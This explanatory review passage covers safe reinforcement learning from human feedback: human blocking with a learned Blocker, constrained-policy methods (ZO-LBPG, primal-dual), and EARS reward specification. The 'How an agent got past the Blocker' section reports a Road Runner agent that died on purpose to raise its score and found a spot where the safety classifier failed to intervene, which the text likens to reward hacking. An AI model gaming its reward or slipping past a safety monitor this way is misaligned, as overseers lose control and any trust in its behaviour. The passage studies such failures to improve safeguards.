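With all weights at 1, the reasons have no effect and the method reduces to plain comparisons. In the hardest version of the game, plain comparisons were as good a starting point as the setting that worked best on Car Racing. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that the ordinary answers in this version contained information about safety. A clip lasts well under a second, so it may end while a car is heading for a pothole but hasn't reached it. No accident has happened, so the user can object to the approach only by giving an ordinary preference. Giving ordinary answers less weight also weakens this early warning. Separating safety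 from other reasons therefore works best when danger is visible at once, as it is with grass.

Small changes in a weight near 1 have large effects. The fitted difference is 2.9 at a weight of 0.95, 3.9 at 0.98 and unlimited at 1, so a weight of 0.98 doesn't mean "98% as important". The program stores the user's reasons as well as the choices, so the developer can change the weights and retrain without asking the user again. The weights are a few numbers in a settings block in the code release, *DROPJ*.

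### When one accident causes another

In the fourth row of the table, the car unexpectedly hit more potholes, although the researchers had lowered only the weight for collisions with cars. When that weight fell to 0.75, the car had more collisions, which knocked it further off its route and into potholes. It had not become less careful about potholes. Lowering the pothole weight also led to more collisions, because other cars ran into the agent's car after a pothole had slowed it down. Kazantzidis and colleagues call this the carry-over effect.

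The weights control how much each kind of accident counts in the user's answers, but not how accidents cause one another, so a developer who cares most about potholes may still have to give collisions a high weight. These results come from ten drives per setting, and the researchers report significance tests only for the simpler game, so the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance.

They hope that common tasks will eventually have standard weights, which operators can adjust before training. They also suggest finding these weights with an evolution strategy, a search method that tries many settings and builds on the best. Each setting would need its own test drives to reveal effects like the one between cars and potholes.

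## Learning without a simulator: human blocking, safety constraints and rewards set in advance

Developers need another way to limit unsafe trials when they lack the recordings to train a simulator or when the task is too complicated to simulate. The oldest method is to let the agent learn in the real environment while a person stands by to stop it.

### Blocking dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on three Atari games. Every step went as follows:

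1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The person looks at the current state and the proposed action before the game receives it.
3. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe action instead, and the agent gets a penalty in place of its reward.
4. The program records the state, the action and whether the person blocked it.

An action counts as catastrophic if the person finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Avoiding such actions is a hard constraint in the sense used earlier. For example, a car that is still learning may drive slowly, but it may never hit a pedestrian. The agent's reward was the game's score, so the person taught it only what to avoid.

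Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so after about four and a half hours a classifier called the Blocker took over from the person. It had been trained on the person's recorded decisions to imitate them. To make missed catastrophes unlikely, a developer can first set the Blocker to block anything slightly suspicious, then make it less strict until the agent can learn the game.

The Blocker has to stay in place permanently because the agent can forget what is dangerous. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe about once every hundred episodes. Making its choices deterministic didn't help, and the attempts stopped completely only when the researchers also switched off learning. This suggests catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from old experience as it trains on new experience. An agent that received large penalties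 but was not blocked also never stopped causing catastrophes.

The researchers forbade the agent to enter the bottom of the screen in Pong and to shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The person and the Blocker together prevented every catastrophe in both games, while an agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each. The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

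### How an agent got past the Blocker

Road Runner was harder. Any death on the first level counted as a catastrophe, and most deaths came from touching the Coyote that chases the player. Blocking cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that still left about 100 deaths per million frames.

An earlier version of the Blocker had failed much more badly. A player who dies at the right moment can repeat part of the first level and collect more points than on the second, so dying on purpose can raise the score. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote. That position looked different from the training examples, and the Blocker failed to intervene. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained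 the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

This is the same weakness as reward hacking, except that the agent exploits an error in the safety classifier instead of the reward model. It also shows why checking the Blocker on held-out recordings is not enough: they come from the agent's first few hours, and the agent behaved differently by the time it found the gap.

### The cost of watching

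Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong, this gave $0.8\ \text{s} \times 166 \times 120$, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. With an agent that careful from the beginning, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimate at least a year.

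A safer agent produces fewer bad examples, so its safety classifier takes more effort to train. ReQueST gets around this shortage by searching for low-reward behaviour in the simulator. Saunders and colleagues made similar proposals two years earlier. They suggested that an agent could look for catastrophes early, while the person is still watching, or use a learned model of the world to recognise a catastrophic action without trying it.

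In these tests, a single action at the last moment could still prevent every catastrophe, but some catastrophes have to be prevented earlier. A player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames before, and the researchers note that driving has both kinds of catastrophe. Human speed is another obstacle. A step in Car Racing lasts about 0.03 seconds, so someone who needs 0.8 seconds per observation would have to slow the game down by a factor of about 27, which can't be done on a real road.

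Human blocking needs no recordings for a simulator, and a blocked action does no harm. However, the agent can still enter unsafe states throughout training. At first the person may react too late, and later the Blocker may be wrong, which remains a risk in deployment. The person must also be present while the agent acts and have a safe action ready, whereas someone judging simulated clips can take their time.

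*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several ways later work has used human takeovers. HG-DAgger, a descendant of DAgger, lets the supervisor decide when to take control, and ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how novel and risky the situation is. RLIF treats the start of each takeover as a negative reward, so the intervention itself indicates what the user dislikes. HIL-SERL stores the corrections both with the demonstrations and with the agent's own experience. In most such systems, the operator still has to monitor the agent, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives the last two jobs to a learned intervention agent, with human takeover as a backup. Unlike the Road Runner Blocker, this agent keeps learning alongside the policy, which should help with behaviour that appears only late in training.

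### Safety limits for every policy that runs

Another approach sets limits on whole policies instead of checking each action. Two constrained reinforcement learning methods do this using only people's judgements, without a known reward function. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) present the earlier one in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) present the later one, ZO-LBPG, in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

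A policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, an expected return $V_r(\theta)$ and an expected safety score $V_g(\theta)$, which is higher for safer behaviour. Both values are averages over runs, with later steps counting slightly less. The aim is to maximise $V_r$ while keeping $V_g$ at or above a limit $b$. The safety margin is $V_g - b$.

A crowd of evaluators acts as the user and answers separate questions about which of two runs is better, which is safer, and whether a single run is safe enough. Neither method fits a reward model. Instead, many evaluators judge the same pair, and the program inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the share who prefer the first run into a difference in return.

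To improve a policy, ZO-LBPG makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, runs both the original and the altered version, and has people judge which did better. For a car, one altered policy might brake a little later and another might steer a little wider. After many comparisons, ZO-LBPG moves the policy in the directions people preferred.

These altered policies also have to drive the car. If the current policy only just meets the safety limit, the version that brakes later may violate the limit, even though the current policy and the next one are both safe. Chen and colleagues therefore count exploration as safe only if every policy that runs, including those used only to collect feedback, meets every limit.

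### The log barrier

ZO-LBPG keeps its distance from the limits by maximising

$$V_r(\theta) + \eta \sum_i \ln\big(V_{g_i}(\theta) - b_i\big)$$

where $i$ runs over the safety limits and $\eta$ is a small positive number. As a margin shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity. When the program calculates an update, it multiplies the direction that would improve each margin by $\eta$ divided by that margin. With $\eta = 0.05$, the factor is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at a margin of 0.05 and 5 at a margin of 0.01. Near a limit, getting away from it outweighs collecting more reward.

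A large policy update could still cross a safety limit. The program can only estimate its margin from each limit, so it uses a cautiously low value for each margin and caps the update so that none shrinks by more than half. It also keeps its random changes to the policy small compared with the margins, so that the altered policies stay within the limits.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with any probability below 1 that the developer chooses, every policy run during training meets all the limits and the final policy comes close to the best permitted one. The proof requires a starting policy that is known to meet every limit with a margin before learning begins. For a car, this could be a policy that drives safely, perhaps by going very slowly. The proof also assumes that the program is given a figure for how strongly a change in the parameters can affect safety, and that the formula linking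 returns to people's answers is correct.

The theorem guarantees that the expected amount of unsafe behaviour stays within the limit throughout training, but it does not rule out a single disaster, because a policy counts as safe if it meets the limit on average. For example, if the limit is an average of ten steps on the grass per drive, a car that drives perfectly nine times out of ten and spends 100 steps on the grass the tenth time meets it. The limit cannot be zero, because no policy could then have a positive margin and the logarithm would be undefined.

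### A guarantee for the average

The primal-dual method of Liu, Kline and Wei instead puts an adjustable weight on safety. The policy maximises $V_r$ plus the weight times the safety margin. The weight increases when the policy falls short of the safety limit and decreases when the policy meets it with room to spare. The weight starts at zero, so at first the method maximises only reward.

The guarantee covers the average safety score of all the policies during training. The average's shortfall below the limit shrinks towards zero with more rounds of training, more evaluators per question and longer runs. But a policy can be unsafe even when the average meets the limit, as when one policy has a margin of −0.2 and another has a margin of +0.2. The method is easier to start than one that needs a known safe policy, since it assumes only that a safe policy exists.

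The faster of the two versions compares runs that start from every possible state, including any unsafe ones, and requires a simulation of the task. The other changes the policy at random, as ZO-LBPG does, and can start runs from ordinary starting states.

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with this second version, first on an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three safety limits, then on training a language model to be more helpful without giving harmful answers.

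| Test | Method | Policies over a limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six states, 64 evaluators | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.58 below the best return |
| | Primal-dual | 66.6% | 0.08 below |
| Six states, 8 evaluators | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.93 below |
| | Primal-dual | 68.9% | 0.18 below |
| Language model | ZO-LBPG | 0% | helpfulness 2.74 |
| | Primal-dual | 43.5% | helpfulness 2.94 |

Caution lowers the return considerably. On the artificial problem, the starting policy had a return of 3.87 and the best permitted policy 5.31. ZO-LBPG closed about 60% of that gap with 64 evaluators per question and 35% with eight. The primal-dual method got much closer to the best permitted policy, but about two thirds of its policies broke a limit along the way. Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain this, because Chen and colleagues tried several settings, and between 33% and 83% of the policies were unsafe under each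 one.

The finding of zero violations is less certain for the language model than for the artificial problem. The smallest margin was 0.025, and the estimates have a standard error of about 0.05, so a slight violation is possible. For the altered policies, the researchers checked only the average in each round, so they could have missed individual unsafe policies.

A larger problem is the number of questions. With eight evaluators, each round on the six-state problem uses 20,480 answers, and the researchers ran 2,000 rounds, for a total of about 41 million answers. At seven seconds per comparison, the time DROPJ's users took, one person would need nine years without a break. Programs supplied all the answers in this test, as they did in Liu, Kline and Wei's own test on ten states. The theory suggests that the number of answers would be hard to reduce, since halving the permitted distance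 from the best return multiplies the leading term in that number by 256.

Nobody has tested either method on driving. ZO-LBPG also runs the original and altered policies with the same random numbers, which makes them easier to compare. This is simple for a language model, but no one can replay the same traffic on a real road. On the artificial problem, the method stayed safe without shared random numbers, but its final gap from the best return was slightly larger, 0.65 instead of 0.58.

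Neither method trains a simulator, so neither causes unsafe visits by recording data for one. Both collect feedback and train in the real environment, where ZO-LBPG allows unsafe visits up to its limit and the primal-dual method can temporarily exceed its limit. Neither could use the few hundred answers from which DROPJ learned to drive.

### A reward before the first trial

Much of the danger in the standard loop comes from alternating between trials and questions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, ask all the questions before the agent does anything. Their method, EARS, uses a weighted sum of features, as Sadigh and colleagues did for driving, but has language models write the features:

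1. One language model plays the user and another a facilitator. From a description of the task and the available measurements, they work out what people might care about and write a few features as short programs. They also guess the likely range of each feature's total over a whole run.
2. The program draws random totals from these ranges. Each set of totals stands for one imagined run.
3. It picks two sets whose ranking is most uncertain, and which differ in at most two features, and asks which is better.
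4. It fits the weights to the answers and repeats steps 2 and 3.

A question about motorway driving might compare an average speed of 100 km/h with ten dangerously short gaps against 80 km/h with none. The user doesn't watch a clip, and the numbers don't come from a learned simulator. Some combinations may be physically impossible, but the answers can still show how much the user values one feature relative to another.

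One version of step 3 considers all the weights that fit the answers so far. If the first run is anywhere from 2 points worse to 3 points better than the second, depending on the weights, the pair scores 5 because it is still unclear which run is better. If the first run is between 1 and 10,000 points better, the pair scores 0 because the answer is already known.

The researchers tested EARS on setting pandemic lockdown rules, choosing insulin doses for diabetes and controlling self-driving vehicles on a simulated highway. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 runs, on a scale where 1 means the same order as the true reward, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For comparison, they asked a language model to write a reward function directly. The table shows some results from tests in which a language model also answered EARS's questions. Both methods used the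 same written description of the goal, which was detailed but realistic.

| Task and true goal | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin, low cost and low risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Highway, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Highway, speed and safe distances | 0.27 | about 0 |

The last row matters most for safe driving. EARS captured a goal based only on speed, but failed when the vehicles also had to keep their distance. An even more detailed description, written from the true reward's code, raised the score only to 0.20. When the answers came from the true reward instead of a language model, EARS did much better than direct writing wherever direct writing did badly, so the problem may have been the language model's answers rather than the features.

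That more favourable test had an advantage, however, because the researchers answered its questions with a substitute reward fitted to the same 500 runs they later used for scoring. They needed a substitute because the true reward can't score an imagined set of totals. In this test, EARS also needed no more comparisons than methods that learn from real runs.

No person answered any of the questions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason about runs that could never happen. Because training takes a lot of computation on these tasks, they also trained no policy on the learned rewards, so no simulated vehicle has driven using a reward from EARS. Even if a learned reward ranks 500 ordinary runs well, an agent trained on it could still hack it. Unlike a ReQueST user, an EARS user would see the hacking only after the agent had done it.

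Neither the questions nor any recording of data causes unsafe visits. But EARS leaves training as dangerous as before, because an agent that learns by trial and error has accidents even with the true reward. A developer would still need a safe way to train the agent, such as a simulator or a person who blocks dangerous actions.

EARS also needs measurements that a short program can use to calculate what matters. The highway test supplied 50 numbers describing the traffic, but Car Racing supplies only an image, so the developer would first need a program that can tell road from grass.
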